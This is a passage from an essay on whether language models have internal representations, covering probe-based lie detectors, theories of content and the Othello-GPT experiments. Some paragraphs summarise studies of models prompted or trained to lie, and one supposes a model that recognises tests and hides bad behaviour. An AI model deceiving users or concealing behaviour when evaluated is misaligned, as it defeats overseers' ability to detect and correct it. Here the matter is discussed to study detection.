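In later work, Herrmann and Levinstein proposed four standards for calling an internal state belief-like. It should track the truth (accuracy), be logically consistent (coherence), be readable by the same method across different subjects (uniformity), and guide what the model writes (use). Marks and Tegmark provided evidence of use by intervening along directions they had found with probes.

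Since these early results, researchers have trained probes on chat models, negated statements and examples of deliberate deception. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who deny basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Their dataset has 8,916 answers from three models, with 15 characters and roughly 100 questions for each. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant.

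In the simpler test, the true answers come after an ordinary assistant prompt and the false ones come after a character prompt, so a probe could succeed by detecting the prompt. In the harder test, von Klinski and colleagues place both answers after the same character prompt. They also built tests in which truth and a suspected confounder favor different answers. In one, they instruct the model to answer in square brackets. For 7 + 6, the correct answer, "(13)", breaks this instruction, while the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it.

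The table gives some of the results for Llama 3.3 70B. A score of 1 means the probe ranks every true answer above every false one, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is completely reversed.

| What the probe learned from | Different prompts | Same character prompt | Brackets test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple true and false statements, in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
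| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| von Klinski and colleagues' new data | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

Several probes that seemed to detect truth were apparently, to a large extent, detecting obedience. The new probe's training data include questions that the model is instructed to answer incorrectly, so an obedient answer is not always a true one. This applies Harding's advice about correlated properties to the training of the probe. As von Klinski and colleagues say, the perfect score on the brackets test is unsurprising, because they designed the training data to remove that confounder. The result with the shared character prompt is more impressive.

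Other confounders probably remain. On another model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests but scored only 0.171 with the shared character prompt. Lies that come from training also seem harder to catch than prompted ones. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained 13 models to lie and looked for evidence in their written reasoning that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every detector based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that had been prompted to lie.

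Even the new probe's success doesn't settle what the activations represent. Von Klinski and colleagues did not intervene on the activations, so they have evidence that the activations carry information, but not that the model uses it. They also discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong. In the remaining data, "this is true" and "this is what the assistant would normally say" always coincide, so the probe could be tracking either. Testing the probe on questions that the assistant consistently gets wrong would help to show which one it tracks.

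## Which theory of content, and does the choice matter?

Suppose Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, and few people hear about it at first. A language model trained before the move still completes "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, points out that this is a mistake if the model's task is to name the capital, but not if its task is to predict what people write, since most people still write "Warsaw". The activations are the same in both cases, so something else must determine which task the model has, and theories of content differ on what that is.

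### Content from a history of selection

On teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of tracking, and it usually has that function because some process selected it for doing so. A heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. Similarly, a frog's state can still have the function of tracking flies when a bee triggers it, which is why the state is wrong in that case.

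But these theories don't all assign the same content. Karen Neander held that the equivalent state in a toad represents small, dark, moving objects, because such objects reliably produce it and responding to them helped toads catch flies. For Ruth Millikan, the state represents food, because the mechanisms that use it succeed only if there is food. Nicholas Shea's theory also gives food, because it bases content on what made the behaviour persist, and frogs kept snapping at black specks because the specks were usually flies or other food. If someone flicks an inedible pellet past the animal, its state is correct on Neander's theory but wrong on Millikan's and Shea's.

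Language models did not evolve, but Goldstein and Levinstein (2026), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training is also a selection process. It keeps the weights that reduce prediction error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help an organism reproduce. Unlike mutations, training updates are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference, because both processes make clear what counts as working properly. Shea's theory doesn't need the analogy, since it already counts learning from feedback as a source of functions.

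### Does training select for tracking text or the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) ask in *The Vector Grounding Problem* whether a model that has only processed text can represent anything other than text. They think it can if its states carry information about the world and training selected those states because they carry it.

They argue that the first condition is met because people wrote the text, and people are in contact with the world. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others, and a language model extends the same chain. Williams is less sure, because people often write about things that are absent, imaginary or false, so words are only loosely correlated with the things they refer to.

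The second condition is harder to meet. Next-token prediction rewards a model for matching the text, even when the text is false. The philosopher Patrick Butlin therefore doubts that this objective can give internal states the function of tracking the world. A model might answer a history question correctly just by tracking which sentences are common.

Coelho Mollo and Millière largely accept this, but argue that later training can supply the missing function. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers by norms such as truthfulness and harmlessness. A second network learns to predict the rankings, and training then adjusts the model to produce answers that this network scores highly. Whether an answer earns a reward now depends partly on the facts. So training can preserve a state *because* it carries information about the world that helps the model give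 true answers, and the state misrepresents the world when that information is wrong.

One could object that raters reward a false answer they believe as much as a true one, so perhaps training selects for tracking what raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a system need not be accurate to have the function of representing the world, since prey animals often raise false alarms about predators. But that doesn't show that training selected for truth rather than approval. The argument seems strongest where raters check the answers, because the answers' truth then explains the approval.

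In a later blog post with the same title, Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a clearer case. Some recent robot models learn from images, language and action together, and training keeps states that help the robot's actions succeed. On their account, adding images is not enough to make a model represent the world. CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, does not represent it, while a chatbot trained only on text can.

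### Maps that the model uses

Structural theories start from relations among vehicles. A structural correspondence is a mapping *f* from vehicles to things in the world that preserves some pattern of relations. Whenever two vehicles *a* and *b* stand in relation *R*, the things *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) stand in relation *S*. On a map, *R* might be "is above" and *S* "is north of". Structural theories can explain error easily, since a map can have one city in the wrong place.

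Correspondences are too common to be sufficient for representation. Distances between activation patterns in a frog's brain might happen to match distances between asteroids in another galaxy. Williams therefore requires the system to *exploit* the correspondence. Later processing must respond to the relations among the vehicles, and the system's success must depend on how well those relations match those among the things represented.

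Some evidence suggests that language models meet the first requirement. Merullo and colleagues found that a model answers questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector to its activations. When they took the vector from the step that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" and added it while the model was processing "China", the answer became "Beijing". Adding the vector had no effect in 37% of cases.

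The second requirement is harder to test, because the statistics of language also resemble the world. Words for similar colours occur in similar contexts, so a model's colour space might match real colours only because it matches the way people use colour words. Williams suggests adjusting a layer's geometry to fit either the world or language use more closely. "Australia" probably occurs with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra", so a researcher could move the activations towards the real capitals or towards the common word pairs, and see which change improves performance more.

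To measure performance, the researcher has to know the model's task, which Williams identifies from its training history. Chen and colleagues changed activations that seemed to encode the coordinates of cities, and two models got worse at naming the right country. Williams objects that these models had only learned to predict text, so the researchers should have measured how probable the answers were, not how accurate. His structural theory therefore relies on teleosemantics for its standard of success. But a text predictor need not represent only text. To imitate someone who is bad at geography, a model might first work out the real capital and then give a wrong one.

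### Content from future corrections

In 2021, Buckner proposed a forward-looking theory on which a state represents whatever the system's own error correction is making it indicate better. Suppose the network that mistakes a cow at night for a horse adjusts after the animal moos, so that the state stops responding to cows. The state was then becoming a better indicator of horses, so its response to the cow was an error.

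This suggests an experiment on the feature that was active on both "coffee" and "coffins". A researcher could continue training the model and record whether the feature stops responding to "coffins". If it does, it represented coffee and was sometimes wrong. If it keeps responding to both words, that favours the view that it represented the letters "coff". The researcher would need to identify the same feature after training had changed the network, which may be difficult.

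It is less clear how the theory applies to a model whose weights no longer change. One could ask what further training *would* do, but training on more text prediction might change the same state differently than training on more human feedback.

### Identical weights, different histories

Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of a person. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) explains that this "Swampman" is a problem for classical teleosemantics because he behaves just like the original, yet the theory implies that his brain states represent nothing, since no process selected them for anything. Shea accepts that Swampman has no settled content at first, but thinks he can acquire it by learning from feedback.

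The equivalent for a network would be a file of random numbers that happened to match a trained model's weights. Something similar can happen in practice when training on human preferences leaves part of a model unchanged. The states that encode capitals might be the same as before, but they have now survived a process that rewards true answers. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, this difference in history could change what the states represent.

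Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, hold that meaning depends on how internal states relate to one another, and that training data and objectives cannot determine it. On that view, the internal states of two networks with identical weights presumably have the same meanings, even if the networks were trained differently.

An interpretability researcher has little reason to care about the difference for its own sake, because identical networks respond in the same way to every input and give the same results on every probe and intervention. History is still useful evidence, since nobody fully understands the weights of a large model, and knowing what training rewarded helps to predict what the model will do in new situations. But history can be useful in this way without determining content.

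*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a 2026 conference abstract, uses a similar thought to argue for a different theory, pointing out that researchers mostly want to know how a component contributes to what people use the system for now. On its proposal, a component's function is whatever it does to help the system perform the task that people designed, deployed or use the system for, even if nobody knows about the component. Roman concrete survives in seawater because of plate-like mineral structures that the Romans knew nothing about, but forming those structures was still the minerals' function.

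This fits much of interpretability research, but it creates a problem for safety. Suppose a model has learned to recognise when it is being tested, and uses this to hide bad behaviour. The state that detects tests doesn't help the system do what its users want, so it seems to lack the function it would need to have content. Yet safety researchers want to find states like this. Teleosemantics handles this case better, since training may well have selected the state for detecting tests.

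The table compares the theories on the two cases.

| Theory | Is "Warsaw" a mistake after the move? | Can identical weights differ in content? |
|---|---|---|
| Teleosemantics | Yes if training selected for truth, no if only for predicting text | Yes, if their histories differ |
| Buckner's forward-looking theory | Depends on what further correction would improve | Yes, if they go on to learn differently |
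| Exploited structure, with the task set by training | Same as teleosemantics | Yes, if training gave them different tasks |
| Relations among internal states | No clear verdict | No |
| Function from current use | Yes in a tool for answering questions, no in one for predicting text | Yes, if people use them differently |

### Othello-GPT

Experiments on a small model that plays Othello show how much researchers can learn without choosing between these theories. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move must trap and flip at least one of the opponent's discs. Li and colleagues trained the model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. It learned to produce legal moves almost every time.

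Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty. Non-linear probes were wrong 1.7% of the time, compared with more than 20% for linear probes. But as Goldstein and Levinstein note, the probe itself might have computed the board from a stored list of moves.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the model's activations until the probe's output for one square changed, then compared the model's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. By this measure, the predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it. The method worked equally well for boards that no legal game could produce, where the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

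Nanda and colleagues later found that the model encodes squares as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, rather than black or white. This explains why the linear probes had done badly. Let *s* be +1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let *t* be +1 when Black is about to move and −1 when White is. The model encodes the product *s* × *t*. To recover the colour, a probe has to multiply by *t* again, which a linear probe can't do. With the new labels, linear probes recovered the board state accurately, and flipping a square's encoding along the direction the probes had found changed the model's predicted moves to match the altered board.

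Other researchers then looked at how the model computes the board. According to Millière and Buckner, it seems to use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right. Goldstein and Levinstein put the number of rules in the thousands. Vafa and colleagues devised stricter tests of whether a model has a coherent picture of its domain. One checks whether the model allows the same continuations after two lists of moves that lead to the same board. They found that models which do well on the usual tests can differ considerably on the stricter ones.

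These experiments answered a real question about content without a theory of content. The hypothesis that the model represents "black" and the hypothesis that it represents "mine" predict different results for linear probes and interventions, and the results matched "mine". The interventions also showed that the model uses the information.

It is less clear whether the states represent a *board*. A list of legal moves determines the position, so anything that matches the board also matches some property of the list. The impossible boards are evidence against the states representing lists, since no list of legal moves leads to them. But one could still hold that the states represent which tokens may come next. Coelho Mollo and Millière favour the board, because tracking it is the most efficient way to predict the moves, and so training plausibly gave the model a further function of predicting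 legal moves. Someone who shares Butlin's doubt could accept the same facts about training and hold that the model's only function is to predict text. Adopting teleosemantics doesn't end this dispute, because the answer also depends on how one describes what training selected for.

The experiments also don't settle how to classify errors. Suppose one of the local rules usually detects that a disc has been flipped, but gets an unusual position wrong. It may have misrepresented the disc, or it may have correctly represented a pattern in the moves, in which case the mistake was relying on that pattern. An engineer would probably respond to either error by training the model on more positions of that kind.

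### Can researchers do without a theory?

Frances Egan's view of content offers a principled reason to leave such questions open. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (Wu, 2026) summarises her view as the claim that theorists posit content to interpret a system, and that content is not an intrinsic property of the system's states. For Egan, the mathematical function that a mechanism computes provides the explanation. Talk of flies or food is a gloss that connects the mathematics to what the researcher wants to explain, and different glosses can suit different purposes.

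Another of Nanda and colleagues' experiments fits this view well. They studied a small network that had learned to add numbers the way a clock does, so that the total starts again from zero after reaching a fixed number *p*. The network places each number on a circle and combines the positions using identities such as

cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*))

where *w* is a multiple of 2π/*p*. This explains how the network gets its answers. Whether the numbers stand for hours or days of the week makes no difference to the explanation, and it would be odd to insist that there must be a fact about which they represent.

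The practical view needs even less philosophy. If a label helps researchers predict and control what a model does, they can use it without asking what makes it true. The 2026 abstract on functions also describes the field's goals in practical terms, including predicting failures, fixing bad behaviour and building more useful models. It cites a 2025 paper by Sharkey and colleagues, many of them interpretability researchers, for these goals. Landau and Keren think the engineers' loose notion of representation has mostly been good enough for engineering.

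Landau and Keren argue that it is not good enough for more ambitious claims. Their example is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, according to which the internal spaces of different models become more alike as the models grow, because they all approach the structure of one reality. Landau and Keren reply that similarity between two models doesn't show what either of them represents. This is a good objection, but the statistical evidence is more damaging. Gröger and colleagues showed that larger models offer more opportunities for accidental similarity, and much of the reported convergence disappeared when they corrected for this.

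Wu replies to Egan more directly that even if content is a matter of interpretation, something must make a system *eligible* to be interpreted in this way. Otherwise a researcher could gloss the ripples on a pond as a word. Egan's defenders can answer that a gloss has to fit a mechanism that does something worth explaining, and the ripples are not such a mechanism. That answer seems adequate for deciding whether to talk about representation at all, but it is less satisfying when researchers disagree about whether a model made a mistake, because each can choose a gloss that supports their own view.

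The practical view has a similar limit. It can treat "the model represents the capital wrongly" as shorthand for "changing this state would give users the answer they want". But the standard for error then comes from the users, so researchers can't cite the error as an independent fact about the model, though the shorthand may be enough for most engineering.

A researcher who wants a theory of content has to choose one, and philosophers still disagree about which is right, and even about what the frog represents. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, accepts that the important question is how representations connect to the world, but denies that Coelho Mollo and Millière have answered it. Coelho Mollo and Millière now say that the best theory for neural networks may differ substantially from the ones philosophers developed for animals.

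Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models meet conditions drawn from the main theories of content, including carrying information, affecting behaviour, mirroring structure and resulting from selection. If they are right, we can conclude that the models represent something without choosing a theory. Their argument doesn't settle what the models represent, because theories can agree that a state represents something and still assign it different contents.

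The right content may not be among the options researchers consider. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models could represent features of the world that matter for prediction or reward but correspond to no human concept. In that case, "coffee" and "the letters *coff*" might both be wrong. A researcher who only cares about prediction would discover the error when the labels stopped predicting what the model does. They could then look for a better description without first settling what makes a description correct.
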